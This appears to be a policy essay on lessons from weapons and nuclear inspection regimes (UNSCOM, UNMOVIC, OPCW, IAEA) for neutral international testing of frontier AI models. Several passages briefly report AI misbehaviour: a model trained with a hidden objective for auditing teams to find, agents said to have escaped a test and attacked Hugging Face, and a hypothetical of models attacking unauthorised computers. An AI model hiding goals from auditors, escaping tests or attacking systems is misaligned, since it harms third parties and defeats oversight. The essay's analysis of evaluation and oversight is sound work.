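AI models also change much faster than the military limits that ceasefire missions monitor. The observers in Sinai still check limits that diplomats wrote in 1979. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so a mission that took as long as the Aceh one to set up and finish would have been reporting on a model that nobody used any more. An AI testing mission's mandate would have to cover future models automatically, and few governments like to consent to inspections of models that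 don't exist yet.

The most important difference is that all five missions monitored whether parties kept commitments they had already made, such as handing over 840 weapons or respecting a line on a map. The United States and China have made no such commitments about their models. A neutral tester could report that a Chinese model helps with cyberattacks, but this would not violate any agreement, and neither government would have agreed beforehand to act on the finding.

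## Mandate: international weapons inspectors

If the United States and China did make commitments about their models, they could give inspectors a legal right, or mandate, to check compliance. A mandate sets out what inspectors may see, which questions they must answer and whom they report to. Inspectors who are refused access that their mandate grants can report a breach of the law, whereas a ceasefire monitor turned back at a roadblock can only complain.

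States usually grant a mandate by joining a treaty, and their consent then lasts until they leave it. The UN Security Council can also impose one, because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every UN member. Inspectors have no troops to enforce either kind of mandate, so a government willing to bear the consequences can still keep them out, as Iraq did for almost four years and as Iran is doing now.

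### Iraq and the borrowed inspectors

After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and every missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Scott Ritter, an American who led some of UNSCOM's inspections, told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that no such organisation had ever existed. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and the sanctions on Iraqi oil would stay in place until they were satisfied.

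Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM until 1997. In September 1991 Iraqi soldiers held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents about nuclear weapons. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the documents. Over seven years UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. In 1995 it got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme, partly by showing that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use.

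But UNSCOM relied on governments for people and information. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. Charles Duelfer, its American deputy head, recalled in a United Nations oral history that his post was reserved for the United States, and that the Iraqis complained about all the "Anglo-Saxons". In October 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors and refused to let the U-2, a spy plane the United States had lent the commission, fly over the country. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had just succeeded Ekéus, withdrew his staff until Russian diplomats defused the crisis.

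Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, so they also wanted eavesdropping equipment that only intelligence agencies had. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), the intercepted signals, encrypted inside other UN data, went by satellite to the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. Some of the spying plainly served the inspections, as when operatives in Romania bugged the hotel room of an Iraqi scientist who was trying to buy banned missile parts. But the American government also wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and intercepts of Iraqi military traffic were useful for that too.

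The arrangement became public in January 1999. Solomon, in *War and Forgetfulness*, quotes a New York Times report that American officials said spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Press extracts collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy include a Washington Post report that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had evidence of this that he considered convincing. They also include Butler's flat denial that his inspectors were spies. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found that diplomats at the UN worried other disarmament work would also suffer.

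By then the inspections had stopped. Butler had withdrawn his staff in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. Russia, China and France insisted on a new agency, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and Butler lost his job.

Iraq began obstructing the inspectors years before the eavesdropping started, so the spying can't explain most of the obstruction. Saddam Hussein had long claimed that the inspectors worked for the CIA, and few people outside Iraq had taken him seriously. The leaks showed that he was partly right, and UNSCOM lost support among governments that might otherwise have defended it.

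### Why UNMOVIC's findings did not stop the invasion

The Council created a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999. According to UNMOVIC, Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA for 16 years, was appointed executive chairman the following month. Blix hired his inspectors as UN employees, whom the Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. He accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return. Iraqi oil revenue paid for the commission, so no government could threaten to withhold funding.

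These reforms dealt with what had gone wrong at UNSCOM, but they didn't get UNMOVIC into Iraq. Saddam Hussein refused to admit it for almost three years and gave way only in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In November, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm.

Inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 inspections by UNMOVIC at 411 sites and 237 by the IAEA at 148 sites, for a total of 968. An October 2003 report held by PolicyArchive (2003) gives more than 750 inspections at 550 sites. The two sources nearly agree on the number of sites, so they probably count separate inspections differently.

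The inspectors found fewer than 20 empty chemical warheads and a type of missile, the Al Samoud 2, that exceeded the permitted range. UNMOVIC had Iraq destroy 72 of these missiles and 47 of their warheads by 17 March, according to the IAEA (2003). Blix told the Security Council that June that his commission had never found significant quantities of banned items or evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes (Blix, 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*).

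The inspectors also tested specific American claims, including that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector recalls that Iraq already had thousands of identical tubes in the 1990s, which inspectors had investigated then. The IAEA concluded in March 2003 that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. It also found that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. After the invasion, a large American-led search found no stockpiles. Duelfer, once UNSCOM's deputy head, wrote the search's main report. A presidential panel, the WMD Commission, called the pre-war assessment of Iraq's weapons "a major intelligence failure".

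The inspectors were right, but their governments went to war anyway. One reason is that the inspectors had found nothing but hadn't shown that there was nothing to find. UNMOVIC conceded in its May 2003 report that neither the inspections nor Iraq's declarations had shortened the long list of unresolved questions about old weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors had a 60% chance of finding any hidden stockpile in those 16 weeks. After they found nothing, an official who had been 50% sure that a stockpile existed should have been 29% sure. One who had been 90% sure should still have been 78% sure, and might have called for an invasion even while accepting the inspectors' report.

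The less charitable explanation is that the American government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for several reasons, and a favourable inspection report would not have stopped it. Blix said in early March that the remaining work would take months, not years. According to UNMOVIC, he submitted a work programme on 17 March and the inspectors left Iraq the next day. The official British inquiry into the war concluded in 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before the peaceful options had run out.

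The findings did influence the Security Council, their intended audience. As PolicyArchive notes, they did not convince a majority of the Council that force was necessary, and the United States and Britain never got the resolution they wanted. Even a more neutral chairman than Blix would have had the same result, because the Council could refuse its approval but could not stop the United States from using force.

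### How the OPCW tests a sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, gets its mandate from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that lets it inspect the sites its members declare. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. No government had used this power when the OPCW described its methods in *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, and none is known to have used it since. Accusing another state of cheating harms the accuser if the inspectors find nothing.

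AI testers could learn most from the OPCW's procedure for samples. Inspectors collect soil, liquid or surface scrapings and divide the material into eight portions. The inspected state gets one, so that it can run its own analysis if it disputes the result. The inspectors analyse two on site, using an instrument that separates the chemicals and measures the masses of their fragments, and compare the readings with a database of more than 5,000 known chemicals. They keep the other five in case the Director-General decides to send the material elsewhere.

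If he does, the portions go through the OPCW's own laboratory. According to slides by Atas, the staff there replace the labels with codes and add two samples, a control to which they have added a chemical and a blank that contains nothing of interest. They then send the set to at least two outside laboratories, which analyse it separately and report back.

The control, the blank and the second laboratory each guard against a different problem. A laboratory that misses the chemical in the control isn't sensitive enough, and one that finds something in the blank has contaminated equipment or is fabricating results. A laboratory that wanted to please its government would have to guess which sample mattered, then hope that a laboratory in another country reported the same false result. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports a nerve agent in 2% of clean samples. If their errors are independent,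 both will do so for the same sample only once in 2,500 times. Requiring both laboratories to agree also means missing more real traces. If each detects a real trace 95% of the time, both will detect it only about 90% of the time.

The OPCW chooses its designated laboratories by testing them. According to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, candidates have 15 days to identify the suspicious chemicals in six samples. To keep its designation, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and one B over three years. A laboratory that fails can lose its designation, and the OPCW then stops sending it real samples (OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*).

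The laboratories do not have to be neutral, because the procedure lets members use the work of laboratories they would never trust on their own. The list that the OPCW (2022) issued in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, includes two laboratories in Russia as well as laboratories in Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. One of the Russian laboratories belongs to the institute where Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents.

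### Spiez and the Salisbury samples

Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Swiss defence ministry, has analysed suspect samples since 1984, when UN experts sent it material from Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran. The laboratory says that people around the world recognise its neutrality and expertise. Its expertise is easier to check than its neutrality, and Swissinfo's *Spiez Laboratory aces chemical weapons test* reports that it once had the best score of 19 institutes in an OPCW examination.

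In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok agent, and the British government blamed Russia. The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) describes how an OPCW team collected its own samples at Britain's request. Four designated laboratories analysed them, and the OPCW confirmed the British identification but did not say who had made or used the poison.

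On 14 April Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, announced that Spiez had found a different chemical, BZ, which he said Western countries had possessed and Russia had not (RFE/RL). Four days later the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that the control sample had contained a chemical used to make BZ. Two laboratories had reported it, as they were supposed to, and it had nothing to do with Salisbury (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018)).

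Lavrov had apparently learned a true detail and used it to support a false conclusion. Spiez was in a poor position to answer him. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes its spokesman as saying that it could "not say or confirm or deny anything", because its contract with the OPCW required secrecy. The OPCW withholds the laboratories' full reports even from its own members, because the reports could reveal which laboratories did the work. That protects the scientists from pressure, but it meant everyone else had to rely on Üzümcü's account.

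The secrecy had also failed. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* quotes the British ambassador, who was alarmed that Russia knew the laboratory's name and might have hacked the laboratory. Dutch authorities had just expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car. The men had train tickets to Switzerland and, according to the Dutch, planned to continue to Spiez.

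### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, for a term due to end in 2005. Early in 2002 the American government, which paid 22% of the budget, demanded that he leave. It accused him of bad management and of starting initiatives without consulting the members. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors and weakened the case for war.

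A motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which removed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The organisation was short of money, and many delegates had reason to fear losing its largest contributor if he stayed.

Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled that his dismissal was unlawful because the reasons given were too vague and he had had no proper chance to answer them. The tribunal added that the head of an international organisation has a fixed term to protect his independence, which would be a worthless protection if the members could dismiss him whenever they liked. It awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in damages.

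The tribunal didn't decide whether Iraq was the motive, and American officials have denied that it was. The case is alarming even on their account, because a government that was unhappy with an inspector's management had him removed without proving anything. By the time of the ruling, he had been out of office for nearly 15 months, his successor was established in the job, and Iraq had been invaded.

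A large contributor doesn't always get its way. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Egyptian head, whose agency had contradicted its claims about Iraq. It found almost no support, and the agency's members reappointed him. By then they knew the American claims had been wrong. They could also refuse to join the campaign against him without endangering the agency, whereas in 2002 the United States had threatened to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons fail.

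### The power to assign blame

For most of its history, the OPCW could report which chemical was used in an attack but not who used it. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to assign blame for attacks in Syria. That body blamed Syria's government for several of them, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

Britain then asked the OPCW's members to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons. They agreed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, above the required two-thirds majority. Russia objected that the Convention contained no such power and that only the Security Council could assign responsibility for an attack. Supporters replied that a ban on chemical weapons means little if nobody may name the user. Russia's legal argument was respectable, since the Convention doesn't mention attribution, but Russia had just blocked the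 Council from assigning responsibility.

The new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia has rejected the team's findings throughout.

The attribution work requires more judgement because it relies on witnesses, flight records and bomb fragments as well as chemistry. Two former inspectors complained in 2019 that, in investigating an attack in the town of Douma, the OPCW had left out evidence that pointed away from the Syrian government. An internal inquiry rejected their complaint on the grounds that the two had not seen the later evidence, and in 2023 the attribution team blamed the Syrian air force for that attack too. The evidence against Syria looks strong, but the organisation would have had an easier time if it had published the inspectors' objections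 with its answers, instead of leaving others to leak them.

### Nuclear inspections and Iran

The IAEA inspects under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to sign a "safeguards" agreement with the agency. These members must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors confirm that none has gone missing. Iran's agreement took effect on 15 May 1974. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors access to more places. Iran applied it for some years without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021.

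The agency's staff report what they found, and a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its agreement. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, the board "shall report" any breach it finds to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the board still has a good deal of freedom over when to do so.

The results of earlier referrals by the IAEA board depended on the UN Security Council. The board reported North Korea in 1993, and the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The board reported Syria in 2011, and the Council did nothing. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*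 (2026).

The present dispute began over uranium traces at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and that on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume cooperation, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the board passed another resolution against the country. The United States and Israel resumed their attacks on 28 February 2026.

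The IAEA can no longer keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, the material it most wants to count. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. The agency now uses commercial satellite images to watch vehicles outside a tunnel at Isfahan.

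On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Britain, France, Germany and the United States said the Statute had required the referral since June 2025 and that they had delayed it to give Iran time (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). Russia and China can veto any sanctions, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

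Iran says the agency is biased. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), accused the agency's staff of "politically influenced reporting" and the board of punishing the victim of an attack. He argued that war had made inspections impossible, that international law excuses a state in that position, and that the agency had stopped inspecting first. He also said the agency had never reported the diversion of a single gram of nuclear material. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation partly because the agency had not condemned the strikes.

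The complaint about the board is stronger than the one about the staff. The resolution's sponsors included one of the countries bombing Iran, and careful measurement cannot make that look impartial. The staff have been precise about what they don't know, saying they cannot conclude that nothing was diverted, which is different from saying that something was. On the day of the first attacks, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and cited resolutions that call such attacks a violation of international law. Iran wanted him to condemn Israel and the United States, but he did not.

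Iran's safety argument explains only part of its conduct. Inspectors face danger in a bombed tunnel during a war, although the agency says no technical obstacle now prevents their return. But that danger is no reason to withhold a written account of the uranium or the location of a fourth enrichment plant. Iran has a more understandable motive for withholding this information, since it may expect anything it tells the inspectors to reach the people choosing targets.

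The standoff continued into late November. In a report of 13 November, the UN nuclear watchdog asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 19 November Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the last quarter, and the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

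### Copying the protections for AI models

The OPCW's sampling procedure is the easiest of these protections to copy, because it changes what testers do and doesn't depend on who they are. Most of its steps have a software equivalent.

| Step | Chemical sample | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix what the test covers | Inspectors seal and label the material | The lead records a digital fingerprint of the weights and checks that customers get the same version |
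| Keep a reference | The inspected state holds one of eight portions | The developer keeps a locked copy for any retest |
| Blind the testers | OPCW staff recode the sample and add a control and a blank | The lead hides the model's name and adds one model with a planted fault and one without |
| Analyse separately | At least two laboratories work alone | Two institutes write their own tasks and run them on the same version |
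| Compare | The laboratories must name the same chemical | The scores must agree within a set margin |

Planting a fault in a model is a practical way to test the testers as well as the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

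Blinding will work less well for language models than it does for chemicals. A chemist can't tell where a soil sample comes from, but a language model's output often includes its maker's name, and experienced testers may recognise its style. A filter could remove the name, though probably not the style.

Agreement between testers is also harder to define for AI models than for chemical samples. Chemists can compare a reading with a database and check whether two laboratories identified the same substance. A model's score depends on which tasks the tester chose and varies from run to run. If two institutes each drew 400 tasks at random from the same pool, and the model passed half of that pool, their scores could differ by seven percentage points through chance alone. The lead would have to decide how large a difference still counts as agreement before seeing any results, or a government could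 call every gap proof of bias.

Splitting the sample causes the most difficulty, because a copy of a model's weights is the whole product, whereas nobody can build a factory from ten grams of its soil. The Russian officers with train tickets to Switzerland were seeking laboratory files, and a laboratory that held an unreleased frontier model would attract better-equipped thieves. The testers should therefore probably go to the model and work on computers that neither they nor the developer can alter alone.

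To help protect companies' trade secrets, the OPCW can run its instruments in a restricted mode that limits what inspectors learn about a sample beyond the chemicals they are looking for. An AI tester could likewise agree to report only whether a model passed certain thresholds. But the OPCW admits that the restriction can stop chemists from fully identifying a sample's contents, and this would be a bigger problem for AI, where nobody has a complete list of the dangers to look for.

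Blix's rules on staff would mostly carry over to AI testing. A lead could employ its own testers and forbid them to take instructions or pay from a government or developer. Like UK AISI, though, it would have to recruit many of them from developers. His rule on intelligence matters more. A tester should take tips from anyone but report only what its own tests confirm. The IAEA did this in Iran. In 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said a warehouse in Tehran was a secret nuclear site. The agency's inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles, so the finding did not rest on the word of Iran's adversary.

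Findings about a model's flaws could also reach one government's intelligence agency, as UNSCOM's intercepts did. To prevent this, the lead could report them to the developer first and then to both rival governments at the same time, and let each government appoint someone to monitor what leaves the building.

To protect its director, an AI testing body could adopt the tribunal's reasoning in Bustani's case, but keep the director in office until a court has ruled on any dismissal. It could appoint the director for one long, non-renewable term and let members dismiss them only for stated misconduct. It would also need its budget committed several years ahead, because a large contributor that couldn't remove the director could still put pressure on the whole body by withholding money.

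The Spiez laboratory gets its samples because the OPCW has a mandate to collect them, and it is trusted partly because it keeps passing examinations. The proposed Swiss AI testing institute would start with no mandate and no examination record, but examinations don't require a treaty. A neutral country could take an open-weight model, plant faults in some copies, and invite American, British, Chinese and Singaporean institutes to find them within 15 days. No developer would have to reveal any secrets, and each government would learn how good the others' testers were.

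## Compliance: whether a neutral tester can have power behind it

Countries that stay out of a rivalry usually have little power over the rivals. This suggests an argument against neutral leadership of AI testing:

1. Nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer consents or somebody compels the developer.
2. Compelling a developer takes legal, market or coercive power over it.
3. The states that have such power over frontier developers are parties to the rivalry.
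4. So a neutral leader can do only what those parties allow.

The argument is missing a step, because a developer could consent. A critic can supply the step by adding that the home state can overrule a willing developer, as the American government did with Anthropic in June 2026. The conclusion then follows if the premises are true.

To test an unreleased model, a tester almost by definition needs the developer's consent or some way to compel access. The exception is theft, and no respectable institute could build a testing programme on that. A neutral tester can still test open-weight models and products already on sale without either.

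Compelling compliance takes power, but the tester doesn't have to hold it. An American and a Chinese company can take a contract dispute to an arbitrator in Geneva, who has no police and can't seize anything. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce arbitrators' awards. But governments had to agree to this in advance, and their courts can still refuse an award that conflicts with public policy. A government would be quicker to make an exception for a frontier model than for an ordinary commercial dispute.

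The EU has some power over developers, so the claim that only the rivals do is false as stated. The Netherlands also has leverage through ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. However, the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China after American pressure, so that leverage has mostly served one side.

Even if the conclusion is true, it weakens the case for a neutral tester less than it seems to. Egypt and Israel decided what the observers in Sinai could do, and allowed them enough to be useful. A neutral tester's prospects depend on how much power others would lend it and what they would want in return.

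### European law

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with sales of €40 billion would risk €1.2 billion. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and fine a developer that denies access. The Commission could therefore hire a Swiss laboratory to test an American model and enforce the laboratory's access under European law.

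So far the Commission has only asked questions. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of such incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said investigations could follow.

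Virkkunen also pointed out that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. A neutral institute could compete for this work. But if the developer picks the expert, the arrangement has the same weakness as Gujarat's old system of pollution audits.

The Act is less useful before a model's release. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the rules do apply once a model escapes its test and affects the European market, as happened at Hugging Face, though even on this reading they would apply only after something has gone wrong. Some lawyers dispute the official's reading, and it could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies,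 according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Commission's leverage over a developer is limited to the value of the developer's European business. Suppose Europe brings in €6 billion of the developer's €40 billion in sales. The company would probably give that up rather than defy an order from Washington. Switzerland has about 2% of the EU's population, so at the same spending per head its market would be worth €120 million, and a Swiss ban on an untested model would inconvenience Swiss users more than the developer.

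### Power in the home states

The American government has shown how much faster a home state can act. It issued the June export-control order after a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It complied anyway, and the government withdrew the order in less than three weeks.

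In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for both the two disputed models and "future models". Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes these terms from a letter by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. An international inspectorate might need years to negotiate a commitment about models that don't exist yet. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major American use of export-control law directly against AI models rather than chips. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

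Few rules apply to this power. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no federal law specifically governs frontier models. Washington could probably arrange informally for a neutral body to test American models, but it could also end the arrangement the same way.

American states offer steadier power because they act through legislation. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. California's law also requires these developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluators access. A state could go further and accept audits by a Swiss or Singaporean institute, but it couldn't overrule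 a federal export control. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order in December 2025 to combat state regulation of AI.

China's government already makes developers register public generative AI services and submit a security assessment before launch. The assessment is largely about banned content, but Beijing could add a joint safety test to it without much new administrative machinery. Both home states therefore have the power to make developers take somebody else's test, but they lack a reason to use that power.

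### Buyers, insurers and publicity

Governments also have power as customers. American federal agencies can generally buy only cloud services that have passed a standard security assessment, often by an accredited outside firm, and suppliers accept this because they want the contracts. A group of middle powers could likewise agree to buy only models that had passed a neutral body's tests. Together they might spend enough to persuade developers to accept testing. But each would be tempted to buy an untested model that was much better than the tested ones, especially if its neighbours were already using it.

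Insurers have made outside inspection routine in shipping. A merchant ship without a certificate from a classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or Norway's DNV, has trouble getting insurance. AI insurers could similarly ask for test results, but they have few past claims on which to base prices, and the richest developers can cover many losses themselves. Insurance would probably put more pressure on the banks and hospitals that use models than on the companies that build them.

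A neutral tester can publish its findings without anyone's help, at least when it tests models that anyone can obtain. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, shows how publication can put pressure on a company. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. It has no legal power over Apple or Microsoft, but they know that both customers and criminals will read the report. A dangerous ability in a model may be harder to remove than a software bug, especially once the weights are public. In such cases, publishing the details after a deadline could help attackers more than it pressured the developer, and the tester would have to hold them back.

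### Reciprocity

Two rivals can also enforce a bargain without a neutral leader, because each can threaten to stop complying if the other does. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and neither government could expel the other's inspectors without losing its own access.

A neutral tester might still help with AI, because a rival's expert who studied a model closely would learn a lot about how it worked. Suppose each government gains 3 units from a test of its rival's model, and loses 4 units from exposing its own if the rival runs the test but only 2 if a discreet third party does. Each government would then be 1 unit worse off if they tested each other's models, but 1 unit better off if the third party tested both.

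An exchange is difficult because the two sides have different things to offer. The American government can already download many of the leading Chinese models and test them in private. If that made a joint test of a Chinese model worth only 1 unit to Washington, Washington would lose by the exchange even if the tester were perfectly discreet. China would have to offer something Washington couldn't already get, such as its developers' unreleased models.

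### Whether using power costs the tester its neutrality

A tester can use some power without taking sides. Switzerland could ban every model that failed a published test, American or Chinese, and still call itself neutral, by analogy with the Hague rule on private arms sales. It would have more trouble making that claim if all the banned models came from one country, even though the rule was impartial. Switzerland learned in 2022 that an angry government can still reject its claim to neutrality when its legal position is defensible.

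Relying on others to enforce its findings is riskier for a neutral tester, because the enforcers usually have other aims. Suppose the Commission hired a Swiss laboratory and then restricted an American model because of its report. American officials who see European technology rules as an attack on American companies would complain about the laboratory too. If Washington used a Swiss finding to keep a Chinese product out of allied countries, Beijing would object even more strongly. The tester could partly protect itself by publishing its criteria before it knew the results and by giving every government the same report on the same day, but it couldn't stop a government from using the report against a rival.

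Private enforcement is also subject to geopolitics. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the main international association of ship classification societies expelled its Russian member, although inspecting hulls has very little to do with the war.

### Dividing the functions

The main reply to the argument from power is that the work can be divided. A neutral body could convene the parties and judge the results, accredited institutes in each home state could run the models, and governments could enforce the outcome. The models would never leave their own countries, so the home states would have less to fear. The neutral body would need a good technical staff, but it would not need a frontier-scale laboratory or its own means of enforcement.

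This is a strong reply to the claim that a neutral leader must have power itself, but it leaves the neutral judge dependent on institutes with close ties to the governments and companies concerned. Hatheway points out that the American institute works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. She argues that the institute therefore isn't independent, however rigorous its tests are. The institute's Chinese counterpart has no known power to obtain an unreleased model. The judge could plant models with hidden faults among the real ones and send observers to watch the tests, which would catch a careless institute and make it harder for a dishonest one to cheat.

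The arrangement also needs governments to commit to acting on the results before they know them. Hatheway writes of the American plans in May that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and the same would be true of an international review. Courts enforce arbitral awards under the New York Convention because their governments have promised to. If Washington and Beijing remained completely free to ignore a finding, the neutral body's judgments would be only advisory.

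### A worked case

Suppose the two governments agree to a trial. A Swiss body chairs it, and each national institute runs one unreleased model from its own country. Each model attempts 400 simulated office jobs and fails if, in more than 5% of them, it attacks a computer that nobody told it to touch. The American model does this in 12 jobs (3%) and the Chinese model in 28 (7%).

The Swiss body has to decide whether the Chinese result is a failure. The Chinese developer can object that a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would do this badly about one time in twenty. The body could order 1,200 more runs. If the rate stayed at 7%, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. To be impartial, the body would have to order the same extra runs for the American model, since its 3% could also be luck. The protocol should have set the rules for these decisions beforehand, because any rule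 the Swiss body invents now will look like a favour to somebody.

Next, the Chinese institute has to hand over its complete logs. It could refuse on security grounds, or hand over only the runs in which nothing happened. Two Swiss observers in the room would make it difficult to leave out runs, but they couldn't prevent a refusal. If the institute refused, the Swiss body could at most announce that it had no basis for a judgement.

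If the result stands, the Chinese developer can repair the model, launch it anyway or publish the weights, while the American developer would advertise that its own model passed. The Chinese government can order a delay, and probably would if it worried about the model attacking Chinese networks. It might be less willing to do so publicly, on the advice of a Swiss committee, during a dispute over chips.

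The US government's decision matters most for the future of the trial. American officials could keep the finding confidential while the Chinese developer fixed the problem, or they could immediately cite it as grounds for a ban. A ban might be justified, but developers would remember it when deciding whether to submit models for testing again. The European Commission could ask for its own evaluation once the model reached the European market.

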